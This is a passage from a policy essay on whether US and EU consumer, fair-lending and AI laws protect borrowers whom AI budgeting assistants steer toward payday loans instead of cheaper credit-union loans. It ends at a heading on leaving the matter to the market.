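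Income from public assistance is the exception, and the CFPB's commentary interprets the term widely to include Social Security, unemployment benefits, food stamps and rent supplements. A lender may still consider whether the payments are large enough and likely to continue, so it could refuse a long loan to someone whose unemployment benefits end next month. But it may not treat a dollar of benefits as worth less than a dollar of wages. The Justice Department enforced this protection in 2012, when it settled with Bank of America over demands that some mortgage applicants with disability income provide a doctor's letter.

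This protection could be especially useful against assistants, because people asking for help with money often say where their income comes from. It does not help a low-paid worker who receives no benefits.

### Two renters with one difference

Suppose two renters each need $500 by Friday, have an income of $2,000 a month and could join the same credit union in time. A budgeting app's assistant usually tells the first about the credit union and the second about a payday lender. If the second renter renews the payday loan four times, it costs about $313 more than the credit union loan. The proof that renter would need for a discrimination claim depends on how the two renters' messages to the assistant differ.

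| Difference between the renters | To prove intentional discrimination | To prove disparate impact, where state law allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | The operator used dialect as a stand-in for race | The assistant sends one racial group to costlier lenders more often, without a good enough reason |
| Neighbourhood | The operator used location as a stand-in for race | The same, with location as the cause |
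| Wages or benefits | The assistant gave a worse answer because the income came from benefits | People on benefits get worse answers more often, if the state protects them |

Dialect is the hardest case under federal law. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. The study did not test loan advice, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. But if the budgeting app's model has a similar bias, the operator probably did not intend it, and the CFPB's rule on proxies requires intent.

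The renter's lawyer might have more success if the operator had found the bias in its own tests and done nothing. Even then, the operator could cite a 1979 Supreme Court case on hiring preferences for veterans, which held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. That was a constitutional case, but judges often apply its reasoning to discrimination statutes. In New Jersey or New York, the lawyer could avoid this dispute over intent by relying on disparate impact, if the state's law covers the app.

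The operator has a better excuse for using location. The second renter may live in a mostly Black area with several payday shops and no credit union, and people generally want local results. The renter could answer that many credit unions accept members online, so the app could show them everywhere and still be useful. The renter's case would be much stronger if the operator used the system prompt to make the model promote the payday lender only in certain postcodes. The NCLC notes that where a lender advertises and opens shops can be evidence of reverse redlining, and a list of postcodes would be similar evidence. The renter would still have to show that race was the reason for the list.

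Benefit income is the most promising case under ECOA because the renter has told the assistant about the protected trait, so no proxy is needed. If changing "my wages" to "my disability benefits" regularly changes the recommendation from the credit union to the payday lender, the operator would have trouble attributing the change to anything but the source of income. It could still argue that it never intended the change, or that the renter was not yet an applicant. *Townstone* helps the renter on the second point, but only for statements that discourage people from applying, and an assistant that never mentions the credit union has made no such statement.

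The renter would have a stronger claim if the assistant wrote that credit unions usually turn down people on disability benefits. The assistant would then be plainly stating that a protected trait will count against the renter, though a court would have to decide whether the new wording covers a company describing other lenders. The CFPB also kept its ban on interview scripts that discourage people because of a protected trait. A system prompt telling the model to warn people on benefits away from credit unions would closely resemble such a script.

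The operator could fix all three disparities by naming the same lender to everyone, whether the credit union or the payday lender. Even if it chose the payday lender, neither renter would have much ground for complaint under ECOA.

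## The European view that vulnerable borrowers need rules set in advance

An operator whose assistant named the same payday lender to everyone could still face legal trouble in the European Union. EU institutions and consumer groups hold that companies selling credit should follow fixed rules from their first customer, so that regulators do not have to wait for people to lose money and then prove why. Some of these rules govern what a company tells people, and others bar lenders from making certain loans, whatever an assistant recommends.

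Supporters argue that general bans have worked poorly on their own. The EU outlawed unfair commercial practices in 2005, yet a 2022 Commission study found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps, according to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations, concludes that lawmakers must draw "clear redlines". Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that much deceptive design was already illegal, but regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the practices spread anyway.

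The 97% figure includes sites with a single mild dark pattern, so it is a poor measure of harm. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at at least €7.9 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal cites a Commission estimate that new rules could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Neither estimate is specific to borrowing.

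Six EU laws or proposals bear on an assistant that recommends loans. Member states have to write a directive into their own law, while a regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly.

| Law | Applies from | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Any business dealing with consumers |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | February 2024 | Online platforms |
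| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Companies that supply or use AI systems |
| Directive 2023/2673 | 19 June 2026 | Companies selling financial services at a distance |
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 | 20 November 2026 | Lenders and credit intermediaries |
| Digital Fairness Act | Still a proposal | Any business dealing with consumers |

### Loans that a lender may not make

Suppose the renter lives in Milan and is €500 short. Italy makes it a crime to lend above a ceiling that it calculates from market rates, so no lender could lawfully offer a loan at 391%. The Consumer Credit Directive requires every member state to have measures against excessive charges, such as caps on interest rates or on the total cost of a loan, but lets each state decide how high to set them.

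A cap also limits how much bad advice can cost, and it reduces that loss by more than any rule about disclosure or design. If the most expensive lawful loan in a country charges 24% a year and a rival charges 12% (both rates are illustrative), the renter would pay about €36 in interest over six months on the first loan and €18 on the second. Steering would cost the renter €18, compared with about $313 for the American renter who renews a payday loan four times.

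Some member states still allow far more expensive short loans. Suppose the renter lives in one of them, and the budgeting app's sponsor can lawfully charge €75 to lend €500 for 14 days.

The directive's 2008 predecessor already covered a loan of that size, so the new one matters more for smaller sums. *Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a guide for lenders, explains that the new directive removes the old €200 minimum, raises the maximum to €100,000 and expressly includes short-term loans and "buy now, pay later" credit. It therefore covers a €45 cash advance with an express fee, which the old directive did not, although member states may apply lighter information rules to loans under €200.

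Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national rules, a year before those rules were due to apply. France did so in September 2025, but several other governments missed the deadline. A directive alone cannot impose duties on a private company, so in a country that is late, the renter has to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

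The duty that helps the renter most requires the lender to check the borrower's income and expenses, and to lend only if the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. The European Parliament gave protection from over-indebtedness as the reason. A payday lender whose profits depend on renewals relies on customers who cannot repay on day 14, which is hard to reconcile with this duty. But the check only has to be proportionate to the size and risk of the loan, so a lender will argue that a €500 loan justifies no more than a quick look at a bank statement.

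The renter also has 14 days to withdraw from the loan without giving a reason. If the lender failed to explain the contract terms, this period extends to 12 months and 14 days, according to Business Review. A renter who borrows on Friday and hears about a credit union on Monday can switch and pay interest only for the days in between. But the renter must return the €500 to withdraw, so switching works only if the credit union agrees to lend.

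### When a recommendation becomes advice

The directive also requires credit marketing to be fair, clear and not misleading, according to Global Relay's summary of Articles 7 and 8. Ads must carry a warning such as "Caution! Borrowing money costs money". Member states must ban ads suggesting that a loan would improve someone's finances, or that existing debts will hardly affect an application. They may also ban ads that stress how quickly or easily people can borrow.

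Under that last option, a member state can forbid an ad from saying "This lender can pay you €500 today" even if it is true, which the FTC would have trouble doing. A sponsored sentence in the budgeting app's reply is paid promotion, so it should count as marketing. The rule is much harder to apply if nobody paid and the model picked up the phrase from payday lenders' websites. The compulsory warning would also do little for the renter, who already knows that borrowing costs money and needs to hear about the cheaper loan.

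Article 16, on advisory services, comes closest to the duty of loyalty that some American scholars want. A company that gives personal recommendations about credit as a separate service must find out about the borrower's finances and needs, consider a sufficiently large number of the loans in its range, and act in the borrower's best interests. It must also disclose whether it considered only its own range or loans from across the market. An app that recommends whichever lender pays it the most would fail the best-interests requirement.

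However, the duty binds only lenders and credit intermediaries, and the directive does not count a company as an intermediary if it merely introduces a borrower to a lender. An app that displays the loan's terms and fills in the application does more than that, but one that only names the lender and adds a link may not. This gives operators a perverse incentive to tell the renter less about the loan. A general assistant that earns nothing from the lender is also outside the definition, because an intermediary has to work for payment.

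Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders and intermediaries to tell people clearly when they present "a personalised offer that is based on automated processing of personal data". This would apply to a comparison service that ranks loans by a member's credit history. The member would learn that software had tailored the offer, but Article 13 does not require the company to reveal whether lenders' fees affected the calculation.

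The directive also requires member states to make independent debt advice available, at limited cost, to people who have trouble repaying or may soon. Lenders must look for borrowers in difficulty and refer them to that advice. The directive puts no such duty on AI assistants, even though a user may tell an assistant about missed rent weeks before any lender finds out.

### Paying for a place in the answer

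The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects the renter even if the app is not an intermediary. It lists practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. Since 2022 the list has included giving search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or payment for a higher ranking.

This is the simplest rule, American or European, to apply to the unlabelled lender in the budgeting app. The FTC would have to show that reasonable people take the answer to be impartial and that the payment matters to them. A European authority would need to prove only the payment and the missing disclosure, if a chat reply counts as a search result. Another article of the directive refers to queries made by "keyword, phrase or other input", which describes a chat message well enough. The operator would argue that lawmakers had web pages and comparison sites in mind in 2019, and that courts should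 read a list of automatic offences narrowly. The authority has the better argument when the renter asked for a lender and the assistant picked one.

A clear "Sponsored" label takes the app off that list, so the authority must use the directive's general test. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it breaches professional diligence, meaning the skill, care and good faith people can reasonably expect from a business, and is also likely to materially distort an average consumer's behaviour. A practice does this by impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a choice they would not otherwise make.

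Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, fined the railway company Trenitalia €5 million because its website mostly showed high-speed trains and did not mention much cheaper regional ones, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice criticises Italian legislation governing unfair commercial practices*. An assistant that describes a high-cost loan accurately but leaves out the credit union does much the same thing. But Trenitalia ran both kinds of train, and passengers expect a railway's timetable to be complete. The company behind the budgeting app could reply that it never offered a full list of lenders. Trenitalia has contested the fine, so the case suggests what the AGCM will attempt but does not settle the law.

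### What Compass Banca changed

The general test depends on how an "average consumer" behaves. EU courts have long described this person as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, though critics object that people don't shop for loans that way. In November 2024, the Court of Justice addressed this objection in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, considered the practice aggressive. The court called it "framing", but the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the word usually refers to a cognitive bias rather than a sales practice.

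According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. It did not treat a risk of bias as enough to make a practice unfair. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) explains that an authority must have "duly established" that the practice materially distorted behaviour in the particular situation. Offering the loan and the insurance at the same time was therefore not automatically unfair.

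The ruling makes a case possible for the renter, but an authority would need evidence that frightened people choose the first lender they see. The app's own tests, for example, might show that far fewer users chose the payday loan when the credit union appeared beside it.

The court also let national authorities order a waiting period between the two contracts once they have found such a practice unfair, unless a milder measure would work as well. A waiting period is a sensible remedy for unnecessary insurance, but it would not suit the renter, who needs the money by Friday and would gain much more from seeing both loans at once.

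The directive has a separate standard for vulnerable people. If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and the company could have foreseen this, the authority asks how an average member of that group would react. The directive lists infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, but not poverty. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, other circumstances can also count, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

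The provision on aggressive practices suits the renter's case better. In judging undue influence, authorities consider whether a company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair a person's judgement. A renter who types that eviction is a week away has told the app about such a misfortune. The operator has a weak excuse if it says that no employee read the message, because it built the app to read such messages and act on them. But the directive dates from 2005, when lawmakers had no reason to decide whether a company counts as knowing what users tell its software.

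### Interfaces and the right to a human

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, including loans sold through an app. Sellers may not design or run an interface in a way that deceives or manipulates customers, or otherwise impairs their ability to decide freely. Each member state must act against at least one of three designs: giving one choice more prominence, asking again after the customer has decided, or making it harder to leave a service than to join it.

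Two of these fit the budgeting app closely. Its "instant cash" button gives the lender more prominence, and it repeats a request when it mentions the lender again after the renter has said no. But a member state has to tackle only one of the three in detail, so the renter's protection may differ between countries. The ban covers companies when they conclude contracts. The lender concludes the loan, so the app's operator would argue that it is outside the rule unless it acts on the lender's behalf.

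The same directive gives customers the right to speak to a person when a company uses a chatbot to explain a financial product. CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023) says that customers can ask for this before signing, during the contract and when it comes up for renewal. A person might notice that the renter cannot repay in 14 days, though an employee of the app or the lender may be no more loyal to the renter than the chatbot is.

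The right to human intervention may be narrower for loans. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* notes that the rules on distance contracts give way where specific legislation already covers a financial service. The Consumer Credit Directive has its own article on explaining loans, and it guarantees human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay. A borrower can probably demand that a person review a refusal, but not necessarily that a person explain the offer. People buying less regulated products may therefore have a clearer right to a human than people taking out a payday loan.

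### Why the Digital Services Act does little here

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's best-known rule on dark patterns, bars online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 25 applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers.

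The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, which a budgeting app does not do when it answers one renter in private. Even if the app were a platform, steering a consumer toward a loan is a commercial practice, so the exclusion would apply and the older directive would govern the case.

The Commission can designate a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which brings extra duties and direct supervision. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. Designation as a search engine would require OpenAI to assess systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection, and to pay for independent audits. Article 25 would still not apply, because it covers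 platforms and not search engines.

The Commission has enforced Article 25 at least once. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified. A decision that takes two years comes too late for a renter facing eviction on Friday, although a fine of that size may persuade other companies to change their designs.

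### Exploiting someone's economic situation

Article 5 of the AI Act seems to fit the renter's case. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if their objective or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can therefore breach the ban without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

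The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of an algorithm that picks out people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble and shows them ads for predatory financial products. The budgeting app closely resembles this example if its system prompt includes an instruction to promote the payday lender whenever a user sounds desperate. It resembles it less if it recommends the same lender to everyone, since it is then not exploiting any particular person's situation.

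"Significant harm" is the harder requirement. The act's preamble includes damage to financial interests and harm that accumulates over time, so a renter who pays €375 in fees and still owes €500 has a serious argument, but one who repays on day 14 and has lost €13 compared with a cheaper loan does not. In a country with a strict price cap, a regulator might struggle to find any single borrower who lost enough. The FTC can rely on small losses spread over many users when it alleges an unfair practice, but that approach is risky under the act because the text refers to harm to a person.

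The operator can also cite the preamble, which states that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. A licensed lender offering a lawful loan in a labelled ad would rely heavily on this. The ban is therefore likely to be most useful against an operator that is already breaking another law, mainly because it adds a much larger fine.

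Other parts of the AI Act add little protection for the renter. Its transparency obligations, reviewed in Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), require a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI system, but the renter already knows this. Its rules for high-risk systems cover AI that assesses creditworthiness, which an assistant does not do if it recommends a lender without scoring the renter.

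### The Digital Fairness Act and the loan exception

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would carry over the content of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation, replacing 27 national versions. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on a text, and the act would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

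The proposal would ban manipulative interfaces for every business that deals with consumers online, which would close the gap that the DSA leaves for private chats. It would also ban ten specific dark patterns in all circumstances, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to that list without a new act of Parliament, so it could ban a trick that spreads among chatbots fairly quickly. This partly answers the objection that fixed rules cannot keep up with technology. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, want the Commission to have this power over the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones.

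The definition of a vulnerable consumer would also change, to cover people in "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair" their judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But the threshold is high. A renter a week from eviction should meet it, while one who is €500 short and calm may not, even though the same loan would harm both. Domínguez de Olazábal describes online vulnerability as situational, and lists financial pressure, exhaustion and loneliness as things that change how people respond to a sales pitch.

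The most promising clause concerns AI agents that make contracts for people. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user has told it to act alone. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 piece by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". It also notes that the clause does not cover financial services.

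This rule would therefore require an agent to reveal its commission when it buys the renter a kettle, but not when it arranges a payday loan. EU lawmakers often leave finance to its own legislation, which is reasonable where that legislation offers the same protection. But the Consumer Credit Directive has no equivalent rule requiring an agent to stop and ask before each loan that earns it a commission. Parliament could fix this with a short amendment that either removes the exception for credit or copies the clause into the directive.

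The Commission also dropped an idea that would have helped vulnerable borrowers. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reported that the Commission's 2025 consultation covered advertising that exploits people's "financial challenges". According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option that the Commission's impact assessment preferred included a ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on such ads does not contain it. The article protects minors and restricts the use of sensitive data, a legal category that includes health information but not a low bank balance.

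### Overlapping rules and a likely first case

Technology companies object that the EU already has enough law. Peters (2026) sets out this position in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that wants stronger enforcement of existing rules. The objection has some basis, because the DSA, Directive 2023/2673 and the proposed act all prohibit manipulative interfaces in nearly the same words. The Commission's proposal would remove the ban in Directive 2023/2673 and rely on the new general rule instead.

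The overlaps cause a different problem for the renter, because several of these laws do not apply when another one does, and a company can argue at length about which one applies. The company behind the budgeting app could tell a credit supervisor that it only introduces borrowers, a DSA regulator that it is not a platform, and a consumer authority that credit law already covers its conduct. Some of these arguments would fail, but each takes time to answer.

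Enforcement has been lighter in Europe than in the United States. Dutch regulators fined Epic Games €1.125 million in 2024 for pressuring children to buy things in Fortnite, partly with misleading countdown timers. Epic had agreed to pay $245 million in refunds in its American billing case. European borrowers currently depend on national authorities, but the Digital Fairness Act and a companion proposal would let the Commission investigate certain EU-wide cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

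Italy's AGCM is the regulator most likely to act first. Its Compass Banca and Trenitalia cases gave it experience with loan sales and hidden cheaper options. In June 2025 it also opened a consumer law case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot's answers might be false. It closed the case in January 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. The case took about seven months, which is quick for a regulator.

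The AGCM could use the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive without proving that the app is a credit intermediary, an online platform or a cause of significant harm. It would probably begin with the lender's undisclosed payment, because that is the easiest breach to prove. The operator might then offer commitments, as DeepSeek did, and promise to label every sponsored loan clearly. If the AGCM accepted only that, the app could still name the payday lender first and the credit union last. To get the cheaper loan shown alongside the payday loan, the AGCM would have to pursue the harder claim, with the evidence of distorted choices required under *Compass Banca*.

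## The view that regulators should hold back

People who favour restraint include the CFPB's leaders since 2025, lenders, and economists who study what happens to poor households when a source of credit disappears. They accept that regulators should punish fraud, but they want them to be slow to interfere with lawful loans or true answers. If a regulator forced the budgeting app to show a credit union's loan beside the payday loan, they would ask how many renters could get the cheaper loan by Friday.

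The case for holding back starts with the cost of making a small loan. A lender has to find the customer, check the application and absorb losses from borrowers who never repay. At 36% APR, a $500 loan earns $6.90 in 14 days. If two borrowers in a hundred repaid nothing, the losses would average $10 a loan. Mark Flannery and Katherine Samolyk, in *Payday Lending: Do the Costs Justify the Price?* (2005), studied store accounts from two payday lenders and concluded that operating costs and defaults explained much of the price.

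Without a payday loan, a borrower may face an overdraft fee or an eviction rather than find a better loan. In *Payday Lenders: Heroes or Villains?* (2011), Adair Morse studied Californian communities after natural disasters. Foreclosures rose by 4.5 per 1,000 homes in the following year, but the presence of payday lenders prevented 1.0 to 1.3 of them. This is good evidence about sudden emergencies, but weaker evidence about renters whose wages never quite cover the rent.

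If the threat of lawsuits led operators to stop their assistants from discussing loans, people would lose useful advice. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes a study in which Tim de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice, put the requests to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated lifetimes in which people followed the answers. Most of the simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, whereas about 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000. But the study concerned saving and investing, and it did not test what happens when a lender pays for the answer.

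### A smaller CFPB

The CFPB has acted on this view. It withdrew its steering circular in 2025, and Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* notes the bureau's commitment to avoiding "novel legal theories". In an April 2025 memo, Mark Paoletta, then the bureau's chief legal officer, told staff to focus on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and to leave more work to the states. He became acting director in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*).

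These officials would probably regard a claim that a chatbot abused a renter's trust as novel. A claim about a hidden payment from a lender would be harder to call novel, since the FTC settled with LendEDU over paid rankings in 2020.

The change has greatly reduced the bureau's casework. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (1 December 2026) that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The bureau had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. It said it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits on its legal authority.

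The CFPB's staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. A CFPB staffing plan would cut the enforcement division from 137 people to 50 and, according to Orrick (2026), the supervision division from 350 to 77. A judge has put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). The nominee, Brian Johnson, cleared the Senate Banking Committee in September on a party-line vote (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026). Johnson is unlikely to reverse course, since Law360's *5 Things To Know About Trump's Latest CFPB Nominee* describes a vision of minimalist rules and legal restraint.

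Some of the shrinkage is no longer the bureau's choice. In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on what the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve, its main source of money, to 6.5% of the Fed's operating expenses. According to Banking Dive, that came to $466.8 million for fiscal 2026, less than the $526.4 million the bureau paid its employees the year before. The administration also tried to stop the funding altogether. A federal judge found that attempt unlawful in September 2026, and Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026) notes that two other judges had ruled similarly. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization, Funding Cuts, and Litigation* (2026) points out that the bureau's legal powers are intact. A later director could therefore use them, but would need the money to hire investigators.

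The public will also see less of what borrowers report. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed abuse of the system by credit repair firms and social media influencers, according to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reported that the bureau has since said it will stop publishing people's own accounts of what went wrong. The large number of template complaints is a fair reason to change the system, but a borrower would use a written account to mention that an assistant had recommended the loan, and readers cannot learn this from the lender's name alone.

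The CFPB's leaders say that states can supervise many of these companies. The argument about federalism is respectable, and many states have strong consumer laws. But GAO found that the bureau had also stopped joining multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with states. The bureau plans to pay less attention to institutions where states have "ample authority", but it has not said which ones.

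### The FTC on states and truthful answers

Some states may have less room to act than the CFPB's argument assumes, because the FTC has proposed a theory that federal law overrides parts of their AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC responded in July by publishing a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) after a 2–0 vote.

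The FTC reasons that AI companies have led people to expect the best answer a system can give, so a company that secretly makes its system pursue some other aim deceives them, whatever its motive. On this reasoning, obeying a state law is no defence. The FTC says federal law "impliedly" preempts any state law that forces a company to deceive people, meaning that the state law gives way even though Congress never said so.

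The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, revised in May 2026 and effective in January 2027. The law can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. The FTC fears that developers will quietly distort accurate answers to avoid liability. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists lending among the decisions where this might happen.

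The preemption argument has a serious weakness, which Sayyed (2026) identified in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by TechFreedom, a think tank wary of regulation. The FTC itself says a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them what its system is designed to do. A company can therefore follow the state law and disclose that it has done so, without any conflict between state and federal law. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC might still argue that such a law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. No court has ruled on the theory, and even a final policy statement would not bind courts.

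The theory should matter less for the renter than it first appears. A state law that made the assistant mention the credit union as well as the lender would add a true and useful fact, though an operator could object to it because "This lender can pay you $500 today" may already be truthful. The added fact would bring the answer closer to what the renter asked for, which is a way to find $500 without losing more than necessary.

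The proposal may even help the renter against the budgeting app. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's objection to companies that steer answers "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". The FTC had ideology in mind, but most users would not expect answers to aim at earning a lender's fee either. Sayyed argues that the principle has to apply to all undisclosed steering or to none. Sayyed also thinks that the FTC needs surveys or other evidence of what people expect, and doubts that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" promise anything definite, which are arguments an operator would use too.

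The proposal does less to address a bias that nobody paid for. The FTC says that errors caused by the limits of the technology do not in themselves break the law, and a bias toward payday lenders that a model learned from web pages is probably such an error.

The proposal could do the most harm in fair lending. An operator that corrected its assistant for sending Black users to costlier lenders might worry about being accused of suppressing accuracy. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center urges the FTC to abandon the proposal for this reason. But if two renters have the same finances, giving both the cheaper option makes neither answer less accurate.

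### Do payday loans leave people worse off?

Economists have studied the effects of high-cost credit for two decades without agreeing. In *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (2011), Brian Melzer studied Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which did not allow payday loans. Using national surveys of families from 1997 to 2002, he compared residents who lived within 25 miles of a state that allowed the loans with residents farther away. Among families earning $15,000 to $50,000, access to payday loans raised the share who had difficulty paying their bills by about 25%. The design is persuasive because families near the border did not choose the neighbouring state's lending law, and lenders did not choose to open shops next door to them.

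Neil Bhutta, Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman reached a different result in *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (2015). They matched one payday lender's applications to credit bureau files. The lender approved people whose scores were above a cutoff, so the researchers could compare applicants just above it with similar applicants just below it. Approval had almost no effect on credit scores and other measures of financial health. They also found that about four in five applicants had no unused credit on a card, which supports the claim that many borrowers have few alternatives.

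The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Melzer measured access to the whole market, while applicants in the other study who were narrowly rejected by one lender could try another. Credit files also do not record skipped dental appointments or late rent payments. Neither study justifies a confident claim about the average borrower, and anyone who tells a court that payday loans are always ruinous or always harmless will face a capable opposing expert.

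A newer study suggests that demand for these loans depends partly on how other companies behave. *In the Red* (2025), by Marco Di Maggio, Angela Ma and Emily Williams, examined lawsuits that forced some banks to stop processing customers' largest payments first, a practice that multiplies overdraft fees. Afterwards, low-income people took out fewer payday loans, spent more on other things and gained access to cheaper mainstream credit, even though the lawsuits did not remove any loan from the market. The study did not involve recommendations, but it weakens the idea that enforcement against a company's conduct must leave poor people with less credit.

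### How long borrowers expect to stay in debt

The CFPB's *Data Point: Payday Lending* (2014) analysed more than 12 million storefront loans over a year. Borrowers renewed over 80% of the loans or followed them with another within 14 days. That figure is accurate but easy to misread, because repeat borrowers account for most of the loans. When counted from each borrower's first loan, about half of the debts ended after no more than one renewal, but 22% went through at least six.

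The renter's example shows how much this spread matters. The credit-union loan costs about $62 in total.

| How the payday loan ends | Total fees | Extra cost compared with the credit-union loan |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid on day 14 | $75 | $13 |
| Repaid after one renewal | $150 | $88 |
| Repaid after four renewals | $375 | $313 |
| Repaid after six renewals | $525 | $463 |

If these old figures still hold, steering would cost about half of borrowers less than $100 and more than a fifth of them at least $463.

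Whether borrowers could reasonably have avoided repeat borrowing depends partly on whether they foresaw it. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman report an experiment with about 1,200 customers of a payday lender in Indiana. They asked the customers how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. The average answer was 70%, and 74% did borrow again. Experts had expected borrowers to be much too optimistic.

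This is the best evidence for restraint, because it contradicts the view that borrowers don't foresee what a loan will lead to. In the researchers' model, a ban on payday loans makes borrowers worse off. But the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their chance of borrowing again by about 20 percentage points, and someone who asks an assistant what to do about the rent may well belong to that group. Customers also valued a reward for staying out of debt so highly that the researchers inferred they wanted help to change their behaviour. Limits on repeat borrowing could make such people better off in the model, and a loan with six fixed payments works in a similar way.

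### A loan that beats nothing can still be the wrong loan

These studies compared people who could get a payday loan with people who could not, or who had more trouble getting one, so none of them measured the effect of steering. In a steering case, the relevant comparison is between the payday loan and a cheaper loan that the same person could have had. A payday loan might save the renter's home and still cost $313 more than necessary.

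A finding that payday loans do no harm on average would not defeat a claim that steering was unfair, because regulators would have to show that a better loan was available and that the assistant's answer led people away from it. They could show this without resolving the disagreement between Melzer and Bhutta. The same requirement limits how far regulators can rely on Melzer, because a renter with no other lender has not lost anything to steering, even if the payday loan turns out badly.

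Allcott and colleagues' findings also give the operator less support than they seem to. They suggest that experienced borrowers understand the risk of staying in debt, as the CFPB assumed in 2020. But a borrower who correctly predicts four renewals may never have heard of a payday alternative loan.

Supporters of restraint have a better reply, which is that steering in the strict sense may be uncommon. If four in five payday applicants have no credit left on a card, perhaps few of them could get a credit-union loan either. A rule against steering would then impose costs on every operator for the benefit of a few borrowers. Some applicants with poor credit might still qualify, since credit unions designed payday alternative loans for people who might otherwise use payday lenders. Answering the objection properly requires knowing how many of an assistant's users would qualify for something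 cheaper.

### Leaving it to the market

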